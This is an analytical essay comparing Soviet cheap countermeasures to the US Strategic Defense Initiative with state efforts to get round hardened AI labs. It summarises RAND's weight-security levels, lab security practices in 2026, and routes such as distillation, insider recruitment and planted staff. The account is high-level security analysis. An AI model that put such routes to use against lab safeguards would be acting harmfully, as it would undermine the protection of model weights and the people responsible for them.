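# The Soviet Asymmetric Response to the Strategic Defense Initiative and Cheap Counters to Hardened AI Labs

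## What SDI proposed, and what hardening an AI lab means

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, the long-range rockets that carry nuclear warheads. President Ronald Reagan announced it in 1983, and the press called it Star Wars. Its planners wanted to put part of the defence in space. Soviet scientists argued that cheap countermeasures could defeat the American system, so Moscow did not need to build one of its own. Governments that want the most advanced AI systems may soon face a similar choice. The companies that build those systems have begun *hardening* their labs, which means improving security so that their models and research are harder to steal. A government that can no longer steal a model might copy it through its public interface, recruit people who know how it works, or build its own.

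### Deterrence and the shield

By the 1970s neither superpower could stop the other's missiles. Each kept enough weapons in silos and submarines to destroy an attacker even after being hit first, so neither had much to gain from striking first. Reagan (1983), in *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, called this deterrence "through the promise of retaliation" and acknowledged that it had worked for more than three decades. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 protected this arrangement by restricting defences, on the reasoning that if one side built a shield, the other would build more missiles. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study for the US Congress, the treaty allowed laboratory research but limited development and testing to fixed, land-based systems, which ruled out weapons in orbit. Each country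 could deploy only one such system.

Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983 asked American scientists for the means to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up an organisation for the work in 1984, and the administration earmarked $26 billion for five years of research, according to Lambeth and Lewis (1988), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*. Many listeners took the speech as a promise of a perfect shield over the American population, but the Office of Technology Assessment found a more roundabout plan in the official statements. Research would first look for defences that cost less than the weapons needed to get through them, and the rest of the plan depended on finding them. Washington would decide in the early or mid-1990s whether to develop such defences, then negotiate with Moscow so that both sides put up shields while cutting their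 missiles. If Moscow refused, officials expected that fewer and fewer Soviet warheads would get through anyway, as long as both sides spent equally.

SDI's designers envisioned several layers of defense, one for each stage of a missile's flight. In the *boost phase*, the first few minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile still carries all its warheads, so one hit stops them all. But the launch sites were deep inside the Soviet Union, so a weapon that could reach them within minutes practically had to be in orbit. In the *midcourse phase*, which lasts about twenty minutes, the warheads coast through space, possibly among decoys that move exactly as they do because there is no air to slow the lighter decoys. The *terminal phase* begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere. The air strips away the light decoys, but the defender has perhaps a minute left.

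Layers are appealing because their effects multiply. If each of three layers stops 80 per cent of what reaches it, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the warheads arrive, fewer than one in a hundred. This calculation holds only if a failure in one layer does not make interception harder in the next. In practice it would, because every missile that survives the boost phase releases its warheads and decoys into the midcourse.

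Moscow read the plan as support for a first strike, because a shield too weak to protect the United States from a full Soviet attack could still limit the damage from retaliation. If the Soviet Union fires 5,000 warheads, a shield that stops nine in ten lets 500 through. If an American attack has first destroyed most of the Soviet force on the ground and only 200 warheads are left, the same shield lets through 20. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, describes a further Soviet fear that Western accounts largely passed over, which was that lasers and other devices in orbit could hit targets on the ground as well as missiles in flight. Soviet officials called these "space-strike weapons", and in June 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev asked Reagan in a letter what difference it made whether missiles or lasers carried out a disarming strike. It is hard to say how much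 of this Moscow believed. Lambeth and Lewis thought that Soviet leaders feared war less than they claimed, and worried more about the worth of the missile force on which their standing as a superpower rested.

### The cost of defeating a defence

Moscow could answer SDI in two broad ways. A *symmetric response* answers a rival's system with one of the same kind, here a Soviet shield. An *asymmetric response* defeats or bypasses the system by different and usually cheaper means, such as decoys. Lambeth and Lewis, writing for the US Air Force, made much the same distinction between "emulative" and "offsetting" responses.

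Whether the asymmetric course is worthwhile depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is the amount the defender must spend to restore its protection for each dollar the attacker spends to defeat it. Suppose the attacker spends $100 million on decoys, and the defender must buy $300 million worth of extra sensors and interceptors to stop as many real warheads as before. The ratio is 3, and a defender with twice the attacker's budget still loses ground in every round. If the defender could restore its protection for $50 million, the ratio would be 0.5 and the attacker would have wasted its money. The original price of the shield does not affect the ratio, so even a ruinously expensive shield can have a ratio below 1 if the next improvement to it is cheap. A defender much richer than its rival might also accept a ratio of 1.5 and simply outspend it.

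The Reagan administration applied this test to its own programme. On 20 February 1985 Paul Nitze, its senior adviser on arms control, explained a "strategic concept" to the World Affairs Council in Philadelphia. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, the concept called for deep cuts in offensive weapons over ten years, then a transition to greater reliance on non-nuclear defences, and eventually no nuclear weapons at all. The speech became better known for the conditions Nitze attached, which were that a defence had to be effective, survive an attack on itself, and cost less at the margin than the means of defeating it.

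Accounts differ on whether that makes three criteria or two, but the substance is the same. Time reported two tests a system must meet to be effective, and the chapter *No Retirement, 1989–2004* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* also names two, "survivability and cost-effectiveness at the margin". Survivability mattered because a shield that an enemy could knock out beforehand would, as Nitze warned, be a tempting target, and so might bring on the war it was supposed to prevent.

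The cost condition addressed a different danger, a Soviet missile build-up. A week after the speech, Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, dictated a private note that the State Department has since published. He observed that the Soviets were arguing that SDI would force them to enlarge their missile force instead of reducing it. If adding defences was cheaper than adding missiles, such a build-up would be futile and Moscow might be persuaded to negotiate. If it was more expensive, the sensible reply was a build-up or a set of good decoys.

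### What an AI lab has to protect

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers. During training, a company runs enormous quantities of text through a program that adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers are called the *model weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without paying for training and without any company monitoring its use. The thief would need computers to run it, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's architecture, its basic layout, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

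Labs also hold *algorithmic secrets*, the techniques and design know-how that make training cheaper or models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a rival who obtained two years' worth of techniques could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

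Model weights and research techniques need different protection. A leading model's weights take up terabytes on servers and are hard to steal unnoticed. A good technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and researchers have to talk to one another to do their work. Weights are therefore much easier to secure than staff knowledge, and a rival who cannot get the weights will probably go after the techniques instead.

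### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights. It used these to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker and includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures added at this level |
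|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, basic access control, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Narrow software interfaces to the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
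| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, occasional integrity tests of employees, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Much of this is ordinary corporate security done thoroughly. The measures that would really trouble a foreign intelligence service fall under a few headings.

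Access control limits who can access the weights and what they can do with them. At SL3, authorised researchers use the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Hardware protections are for cases where software can no longer be trusted. The simplest is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a server. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days to leak out, which gives a monitoring team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Confidential computing, also part of SL4, keeps the weights encrypted even while a processor is using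 them. In mid-2024 RAND considered that technology promising but not yet ready for production.

Isolated networks have no connection to the outside world, but an AI lab's customers reach the model over the internet. The SL5 benchmark exempts weights in production use from full isolation and calls for research into special hardware to protect them. Staff vetting ranges from insider-threat programmes at SL3 to integrity tests at SL4, and it has to go further to protect algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the top two levels of their own parallel scale would require government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. They suspect that productivity would suffer more than it would from securing weights.

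In 2024 RAND stated that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Experts disagreed about the upper end of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and explicitly not as a standard that a lab can pass or fail.

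Two of RAND's observations connect the scale with Nitze's test. The first is that the cost of an attack should be measured at the margin. A new flaw in a web browser might sell for $500,000, but a state that already has a stock of such flaws and the people to use them pays far less than that for one more operation. The second is that money spent against one type of attack does not protect against the others. A lab with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed employee or a burglar.

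### Where the labs stand in 2026

Labs say more about their security measures than about the overall level of security those measures provide. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives no RAND level for the company, which makes the Claude models. It uses Anthropic's own scale, on which the current safeguards, ASL-3, are meant to leave the weights "highly protected against most attackers'" attempts at theft. That claim does not cover every attacker, and the company adds that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

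Anthropic has also tested security closer to the top of RAND's scale. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a small prototype of the company's main research workflows under "extreme security practices", including isolated networks. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had built the prototype and was using it to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity. It had postponed the matching physical security in favour of other work, but planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. The prototype is progress, but it is still far from a lab that operates behind an air gap.

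OpenAI tightened its security because of what its own model could do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI had already listed new controls for its more capable models, including isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of weights, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet them. When OpenAI later reported on the effort, a significant number of Astra workloads had still not moved to the new environments. Some of these controls are meant as much to contain a dangerous model as to prevent theft. Labs therefore have reasons besides fear of foreign theft to increase their security, and they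 may well keep doing so even if no rival is caught trying to steal a model.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to describe planned security levels. According to the blog ailabwatch, the company's safety framework recommends moving from about SL2 to about SL4 as models become more capable, reserving about SL4 for systems that can do AI research largely without people. The blog says there is no reason to find the plan credible, because it lacks details and is not binding.

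Only outside estimates exist of the level labs have reached. The newsletter attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed slightly lower, with most labs finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3 and a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4, but stressed that none of this was public. Reported incidents fit the lower half of the scale. attacksurfaceai cites reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology, and that in April 2026 an unauthorised group gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Neither report describes a theft of model weights, which RAND's scale was built to protect.

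### Matching the barrier or going round it

If these estimates are about right, a determined state can probably still steal weights, because SL3 is not meant to stop one. If labs reach SL4 or SL5, theft becomes slow, risky and expensive. The interesting question is whether a rival would then build a matching programme or look for a way around the defences.

The vocabulary of the 1980s needs some adjustment for AI labs. SDI threatened to devalue weapons that the Soviet Union already owned, whereas a hardened lab withholds something that the rival wants. The rival would get no closer to having it by hardening its own labs. The nearest equivalent of a Soviet shield is probably domestic substitution, in which the rival makes its own chips and trains its own models at something like the full price. It is less clear that this counts as a way around lab security, since a government might do it however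 secure American labs were. Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the recruitment of insiders look more like countermeasures in the Soviet scientists' sense. But RAND counts distillation, bribery and the planting of job candidates among its 38 forms of attack, so a lab that fully met SL5 would have had to spend money against them as well. How much it would have to spend for each dollar the rival spends is a question of cost exchange.

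## The Soviet scientists' case for cheap countermeasures, 1983–1986

In November 1983, eight months after Reagan's speech, a group of civilian scientists in Moscow finished a study of the space weapons he seemed to have in mind. They concluded that the Soviet Union could defeat such a shield much faster than the United States could build one, and at 1 or 2 per cent of the cost. The three men behind the study all knew American physicists well, and Soviet leaders listened to at least one of them.

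### The scientists and their American contacts

Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who worked on nuclear fusion and powerful lasers, became vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1978, in his early forties. His knowledge of lasers also made him an adviser on advanced weapons to the Communist Party's Central Committee, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), a tribute by four friends after his death. Around 1980 he took part in a Central Committee review of a proposal to defend the Soviet Union with interceptors in orbit. The reviewers rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable, so Velikhov had already considered the arguments over space-based defense about three years before Reagan raised the idea publicly.

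Velikhov had been friends with Mikhail Gorbachev since their student days and accompanied him to London in 1984, the year before Gorbachev took power. Earlier leaders also listened to him. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), his colleague Roald Sagdeev recalled that Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader at the time of Reagan's speech, had helped bring Velikhov into the Politburo's working groups. Velikhov later encouraged Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, to sign letters to the American scientists Carl Sagan and Richard Garwin.

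Sagdeev was a theorist of plasmas, the hot charged gases in which fusion takes place, and had run the Academy's Space Research Institute for ten years. Andrei Kokoshin, an engineer who had turned to military history, headed the political-military department of the Academy's Institute of the USA and Canada. Von Hippel (2013) writes in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* that all three spoke fluent English and were comfortable with Americans.

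Frank von Hippel knew them because he chaired the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group founded by veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project. In the late 1960s American physicists had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues that fairly simple countermeasures could defeat missile defences, and those talks had helped lead to the ABM Treaty. A few months after Reagan's speech, Velikhov's circle wrote to the federation to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, replied that they had not, and in November 1983 the federation's leaders flew to Moscow.

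Garwin, a physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, did much of the technical teaching. Von Hippel credits him with bringing the Soviet scientists up to date on the weaknesses of the American proposals, such as the vulnerability of huge orbiting laser stations and the difficulty of telling light decoys from warheads in space. In *Space weapons*, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed an article by Velikhov directly after one by Garwin and John Pike, and its editors observed that Velikhov essentially agreed with Garwin and Pike.

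Soviet and American critics had the same arguments and largely the same published sources, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent findings. But well-informed Americans could check the Soviet group's claims, which was unusual for a Soviet study of weapons.

### The official commission and the public Committee

Velikhov led two separate inquiries into the American programme. For the first, which was official, the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinated the arms industry, appointed a panel of scientists, officers and industry representatives under him shortly after Reagan's speech. The panel was to assess *directed-energy weapons*, which destroy a target with a beam of light or particles. It judged that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Pavel Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs this inquiry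 from an interview with a participant in Soviet arms-control policy and from the papers of a Central Committee adviser.

Soviet engineers had their own reasons to doubt laser missile defence. They had worked on high-power lasers for this purpose through much of the 1970s, in a programme called Terra-3. The government ended it in 1978, after the lasers failed to reach the performance needed to stop a warhead.

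The Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which the Academy launched at a conference in May 1983, conducted the second inquiry. Velikhov chaired it, with Sagdeev and Kokoshin among his deputies. Its members included geneticists and the director of the Hermitage Museum, and most were not weapons specialists. A smaller working group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin wrote the technical study.

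That study came out in stages, so accounts date it differently. Drafts circulated in Moscow in 1983, and the group dates the study to November of that year in its own English summary. The Federation of American Scientists published the summary in January 1984 in *U.S.–Soviet Forum on Nuclear Winter*. Von Hippel dates the published report to 1984. In 1986 the group's three leaders published a book-length version, *Weaponry in Space: The Dilemma of Security*.

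Velikhov told an American television crew in December 1986 that the government sometimes appointed him as an expert, but that in general he was chairman of the public Committee (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986).

Podvig thinks the two inquiries almost certainly reached very similar conclusions, but they gave the government different advice. The official panel's best-known finding concerned timing. A minister who accepted it could still fund Soviet beam weapons to be ready by 2000, and internal reports did recommend that research continue. Podvig suspects that this helped the arms industry argue for its own programme. The public Committee's finding that cheap devices could defeat the shield was a much stronger reason not to build a Soviet one.

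The Committee apparently used no secret information, although some of its leaders may have had access to it. Von Hippel noted in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter that its members calculated from basic physics and cited Western journals such as *Aviation Week* when discussing particular weapons. Outsiders could therefore follow the reasoning, but they could learn much less about whether Soviet factories could produce the countermeasures, because the Soviet Union had no equivalent of *Aviation Week*.

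### What the working group calculated

The group first considered a laser station with a power of 5 megawatts and a mirror 4 metres across, which it thought engineers could build within eight to ten years. About 18 such stations could destroy up to 100 missiles in 15 minutes, provided the Soviet Union spread out its launches. If Soviet engineers toughened the missiles' skins to withstand 10 to 20 kilojoules per square centimetre, the stations could not destroy any.

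Defending against a real attack would mean destroying 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, and each station would then need a 15-metre mirror, 60 megawatts of power and 700 to 800 tonnes of fuel instead of 45. The required rate rises from one missile every nine seconds to ten every second, a factor of 90. A laser beam's intensity at a given distance grows with its power and with the square of the mirror's diameter, so the larger station's beam would be about 170 times as intense as the smaller one's (12 × 14). The United States would need a rocket considerably heavier than the Space Shuttle to put such stations in orbit. The group thought an effective system would need at least 50 stations and estimated the cost of this one layer at roughly $400 billion.

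All this assumed equipment that never failed. The group also considered a defence with three layers, each 90 per cent reliable. If the Soviet Union fired 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each, 10 of the 10,000 warheads would get through. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for the country they hit, so the calculation is a good argument against promises of a perfect shield. It is a poor argument against the officials who wanted only to blunt an attack, since stopping 9,990 of the 10,000 warheads would have exceeded their hopes.

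### How the countermeasures work

Thomas Krebs, until recently the Pentagon's chief analyst of Soviet space warfare, gave the fullest reply to the critics in September 1985. He prepared it for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, whose website lists it under a different author's name, as Huber (1985), *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System*. Krebs objected to each proposed countermeasure in turn.

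*Fast-burn boosters* shorten the boost phase. Soviet missiles of the period burned for three to five minutes. A missile with faster-burning engines could finish in 50 to 60 seconds, leaving the defence much less time to find and hit it. On a low trajectory it could also finish while still inside the atmosphere, where some of the proposed weapons could not reach it. However, the missile needs a heavy coating against the heat of its ascent, so it carries fewer warheads, and buffeting by the air makes it less accurate. After burnout, the defence can still attack the *bus*, the small vehicle that carries the warheads and releases them one by one. A designer could do without the bus by releasing the warheads inside the atmosphere, but light decoys would be useless there. Krebs nevertheless conceded that fast-burn boosters could present problems if the Soviets solved these difficulties.

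Spinning a missile protects it against lasers that work by heat. Such a laser has to hold its beam on one patch of metal until the patch weakens, and rotation spreads the beam's energy over a band around the body. Krebs accepted that this would roughly triple the area and therefore the time needed. An ablative coating chars and boils off under the beam, carrying the heat away, while a polished surface reflects part of the light. But exhaust can dirty the polish on the way up, and a bright enough laser damages the surface, which then absorbs more light and degrades further. None of these measures helps against an interceptor that collides with the missile. X-ray lasers and pulsed lasers also bypass part of the protection, because they deliver their energy as a sudden shock.

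*Decoys* are used mainly in the midcourse phase. The attacker can release many balloons and put warheads inside only a few, so the defender has to examine or shoot at them all. A convincing decoy must match a warhead's size, shape, temperature and radar reflection. Krebs proposed testing balloons with a weak laser pulse, which would push an empty balloon noticeably more than one with a warhead in it. The method seems sound in principle, but the defender would have to test thousands of objects before they re-entered the atmosphere.

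*Saturation* means presenting more targets than the defence can handle. The attacker can build more missiles, put more warheads on each, or launch everything at once. Krebs estimated that the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, carried 10 to 14 warheads and had room for several dozen. He didn't consider a mass launch a new problem, since American planners already expected one and would have to design the shield for it.

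The remaining countermeasures attack the shield itself. A laser station is large and expensive, and it orbits for years before it has any missiles to shoot at. A *space mine* is a small satellite that stays close to such a station in peacetime and explodes on command. An *anti-satellite weapon* (ASAT) can instead climb directly from the ground, or scatter fragments that damage the station by hitting it at high speed. Lasers could blind the station's sensors, and a nuclear explosion in space could damage its electronics.

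Krebs suggested protecting each station from mines with a surrounding zone in which the United States would destroy any unauthorised object. He also recommended some 2,000 small weapon carriers in place of 50 huge ones, so that no single loss would matter much. The existing Soviet ASAT needed an orbit or two to catch its target, which gave the target time to shoot back or move away. An attack on the shield would also warn Washington that missiles might follow, so American forces would be on alert before any warheads arrived. This warning is a serious problem for a country planning a surprise attack, but less so for one that is retaliating, because the war has already begun.

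Some of the most effective countermeasures on the list were weapons that Velikhov, the Committee's chairman, hoped to see banned, because the scientists also wanted to keep weapons out of space. Andropov had announced a halt to Soviet ASAT tests in August 1983, partly in response to an international campaign by scientists, and Velikhov was still citing the halt with approval in December 1986.

### An illustrative calculation

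A simple calculation shows how two of these measures work together. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real laser. Suppose a laser must stay on one missile for a certain *dwell time* to destroy it, and then turns at once to the next. The number of lasers that must be within range of the launch sites is

lasers needed in view = missiles × dwell time ÷ usable boost time

Against 1,400 missiles, about the size of the Soviet land-based force, with a dwell time of 2 seconds per missile and 200 seconds of usable boost time, the defence would need 1,400 × 2 ÷ 200 = 14 lasers in view. Spinning the missiles would triple the dwell time to 6 seconds, and fast-burn engines would cut the usable time to 50 seconds. The defence would then need 1,400 × 6 ÷ 50 = 168 lasers, twelve times as many, against the same number of missiles.

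The whole fleet would have to be larger still, because most of the satellites would be away from the launch sites at any given moment. If one in ten were overhead, the totals would be 140 and 1,680. The formula also leaves out the time needed to detect a launch and to move the beam from one missile to another, which would increase the numbers.

The defender could respond with a laser twelve times as intense, which would destroy a missile in a twelfth of the time and bring the number back to 14. Krebs took another reply from preliminary calculations at the American weapons laboratories, which suggested that the number of satellites had to grow only with the square root of the number of missiles. Robert Jastrow, a former NASA physicist, calculated that if a defence had 100 satellites against 1,400 missiles and the Soviets added 5,600 more missiles, 200 satellites would be enough.

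The square root probably comes from distance. With more satellites in orbit, the nearest one is closer to each missile, so its beam spreads less and destroys the missile sooner. Twice as many satellites, each working twice as fast, can destroy four times as many missiles. By that rule, the twelvefold burden in the example would require only about 3.5 times as many lasers, or 48 instead of 168. But the rule holds only while extra satellites shorten the distance, which cannot be less than the height of their orbit. Missiles grouped in a small area would also be within range of fewer satellites. Krebs acknowledged that advantage, though he thought moving the Soviet force would be prohibitively expensive.

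The dispute over saturation depended largely on questions of geometry and laser power that nobody could settle before the lasers existed. The case for fast-burn boosters was stronger, because a shorter boost phase leaves less time for every weapon that has to strike during it.

### Harder to build than to list

Krebs objected more broadly that critics added up countermeasures as though one missile could carry them all. A missile can lift only a fixed weight, so each kilogram of coating or shielding displaces part of a warhead or some decoys. Measures that protect the missile in the boost phase therefore weaken the attack in midcourse. Several countermeasures work against only one type of weapon, and a shield with several layers would use more than one type. The Soviets would also have to redesign their missiles before they knew which shield the Americans would build.

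The point about weight is a good one, and it means that the benefits of the listed measures should not be multiplied as if none of them added weight. The point about uncertainty is weaker. If Moscow did not know what it would have to defeat, it could do research cheaply and wait for the Americans, who had to choose a design first and then live with the response.

Krebs also argued that a shield would destroy warheads more or less at random, so a Soviet planner could never be sure which targets would be hit. He said the Soviet Union would face "grave uncertainty" even if it doubled or tripled its warheads against a shield that was only half effective. This is a real obstacle to a first strike on American missile silos, because every silo that survives can fire back. But the Soviet scientists were mainly concerned with retaliation, which only requires that many warheads hit something important,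 and a half-effective shield would let thousands through.

The shield was at least as hypothetical as the countermeasures, which had been criticized for existing only on paper. Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's chief engineer, told Congress in November 1983 that the shield posed a dozen problems, each as hard as the atomic bomb project or the Moon landings. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Stone replied at the same hearings that those projects had been contests against nature, whereas the shield would be a contest against Soviet scientists, who had the easier task.

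Krebs predicted that Moscow would respond to the shield by building defences of its own, relying more on bombers and cruise missiles that fly below a shield in space, and campaigning against SDI in the West, which he called a very low-cost course. The last two are ways around the shield. He therefore disagreed with the scientists mostly about whether Soviet engineers could defeat it by modifying missiles, and much less about whether Moscow would look for a cheaper response than matching it.

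### The public case and its reception in Moscow

By September 1985 the scientists' view had reached Gorbachev, who had consulted Velikhov and Sagdeev and told *Time* that missile defence was "sheer fantasy". On 16 December two Soviet military writers listed possible responses, including space mines, coated missiles and a larger, more accurate missile force. Two days later Velikhov and Sagdeev appeared at a Moscow press conference with Georgy Arbatov, the Kremlin's chief adviser on the United States, and a general from the armed forces staff.

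Velikhov denied that the Soviet Union would match SDI. *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted him as saying that "we are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind. But the government had approved a large matching research programme five months earlier, and Velikhov, as an adviser on advanced weapons, probably knew of it. He also said that the Soviet responses would be twice as cost-effective as SDI. If the newspaper reported him correctly, that was a far more modest claim than the 1983 figure of 1 or 2 per cent.

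In December 1986, a panel of leading researchers presented a report at another Moscow press conference. They described the American system as fragile and complex, and said that a combination of orbiting mines, lasers, new missiles and other devices could overcome it for a fraction of its cost. The Los Angeles Times, in *The World* (1986), called this the first detailed Soviet statement on possible responses. But the Committee's summary had been available in English for almost three years, although it dealt mostly with the shield's weaknesses.

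American analysts disagreed about how to take such statements. Von Hippel thought in 1984 that the Committee's leaders were serious about arms control and that it would be wrong to dismiss it as a propaganda vehicle. Lambeth and Lewis looked at the Soviet campaign as a whole and reasoned that Soviet leaders would not have worked so hard to stop SDI if they had been certain it would fail. Both readings can be right, because the scientists could believe their own calculations while the leadership remained unsure.

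The participants' later accounts differ in emphasis. Von Hippel gives the scientists a good deal of credit. He says that Sagdeev and Kokoshin's group urged an "asymmetric response" in 1984, and that the Soviet Union phased out most of its own SDI-type programmes in the two years after Gorbachev's interview. The English summary of 1983 contains the idea but not the phrase. Sagdeev was less triumphant. "If Americans oversold SDI, we Russians overbought it," he said, as quoted by Westwick. Kokoshin went on to become secretary of Russia's Security Council and a member of parliament. His *Ensuring Strategic Stability in the Past and Present* (2011) sets out the argument that Russia would have to keep modernising its offensive missiles as American defences grew. This continues the reasoning of 1983, though it supports new weapons as much as cheap ones.

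The documents support Sagdeev's version for the first few years. Podvig found that none of the sceptical studies could stop the arms industry from pressing for a broad programme to match SDI. Soviet design bureaus and ministries had seized on SDI as a chance to advance their own projects, and a cheap response would bring them very little money. In his December 1986 interview, Velikhov nonetheless maintained that the Soviet Union had no basic interest in an arms race because it had no private arms makers.

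## From a matching programme in 1985 to countermeasures in 1987

On 15 July 1985 the Soviet government approved a large research programme on missile defence, although Velikhov's scientists had spent two years arguing that the country did not need one. About two years later it approved a programme of countermeasures. Podvig reconstructs both decisions from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who had joined the Central Committee's staff in 1974. According to Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Kataev was deputy chief of the department that oversaw the arms industry and headed its section on disarmament, so he saw both weapons proposals and negotiating positions. His papers are a good record of what the ministries asked for and what the government approved, but a weaker guide to what Gorbachev and his colleagues thought.

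### The decision of July 1985

The programme began in the ministries that built Soviet weapons. By the summer of 1985 they had combined their proposals into one package for a joint decision by the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. Some political and military leaders thought that missile defences would make war more likely, but they had no worked-out alternative, and the arms industry did not normally consider such worries in its planning. The timing also helped the ministries, because Washington was debating whether to keep observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that limited long-range missiles and bombers, and many in Moscow thought that arms control was collapsing.

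The decision's stated aim was to have the technology for a defence with several layers ready by 1995, in case the Soviet Union needed one. It did not commit the country to deploying anything. The government divided the work between two ministries and gave each an umbrella programme.

*D-20*, under the Ministry of Radio Industry, covered ground-based defences. Its central project was the A-135, a missile defence for Moscow, which the ABM Treaty allowed. Engineers were to have it ready for tests in 1987 and to produce early designs for two successors, the A-235 and A-1035, by 1988. D-20 also included short-range defences for particular sites. The S-550 was to be a movable system for especially important sites. Sambo apparently relied on metal rods to destroy warheads just above a missile silo, so close that the silo would still have to withstand a nuclear explosion. Other teams worked on large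 computers, new interceptors, and sensors that could tell warheads from decoys.

*SK-1000* belonged to the Ministry of General Machine Building, which built missiles and spacecraft. It was closer to what Reagan had described, and included research on beam weapons that could destroy missiles in their boost phase or warheads in space. Its most advanced projects, however, were anti-satellite weapons. Skif was an orbiting laser, Kaskad was an orbiting launcher of interceptors, and Kamin was a space mine project. Naryad-V would launch interceptors from the ground on SS-19 missiles. The ministry was also to study weapons that could strike the Earth from space, which Moscow was accusing Washington of building.

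Podvig writes that most of the projects existed before 1985 and very few were new, though he gives no exact count. The government had first approved the A-135 and A-235 in 1978, the S-550 continued a project from the early 1960s, and work on Skif and Kaskad dated from 1976. Naryad-V and Kamin were among the new ones. The ministry also placed almost every launcher and satellite the country was developing under SK-1000, from the Energia rocket and the Buran space shuttle to the Mir space station and navigation satellites. Podvig suspects it did so to get more reliable funding. Navigation satellites do nothing to stop missiles, so the size of SK-1000 on paper greatly overstates the effort to match SDI.

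"Symmetric" is only a rough description of the 1985 programme. D-20 and the beam-weapon research were attempts to build something like SDI, but the space mines and ground-launched interceptors came directly from the scientists' list of ways to defeat SDI.

### Why a doubtful shield caused alarm

If SDI was unlikely to work, Moscow could have let the Americans waste their money. Westwick gives two main reasons why it did not. The design bureaus wanted contracts for similar systems, and many officials feared the "space-strike weapons" that might come out of SDI.

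The fear had some technical basis. A 25-megawatt laser in orbit, powerful enough to put a kilojoule on each square centimetre of a rising missile, might deliver a similar dose to a target on the ground, more than enough to start fires or kill people. American weapons designers were also discussing nuclear devices that would channel most of an explosion's energy in one direction. In one scenario, a small bomb 36,000 kilometres up would send down enough microwaves to ruin electronics across an area larger than Moscow. Such an attack would come with almost no warning, and it was unclear what the Soviet Union could threaten in return, since few people would believe that it would destroy New York in retaliation for damaged electronics.

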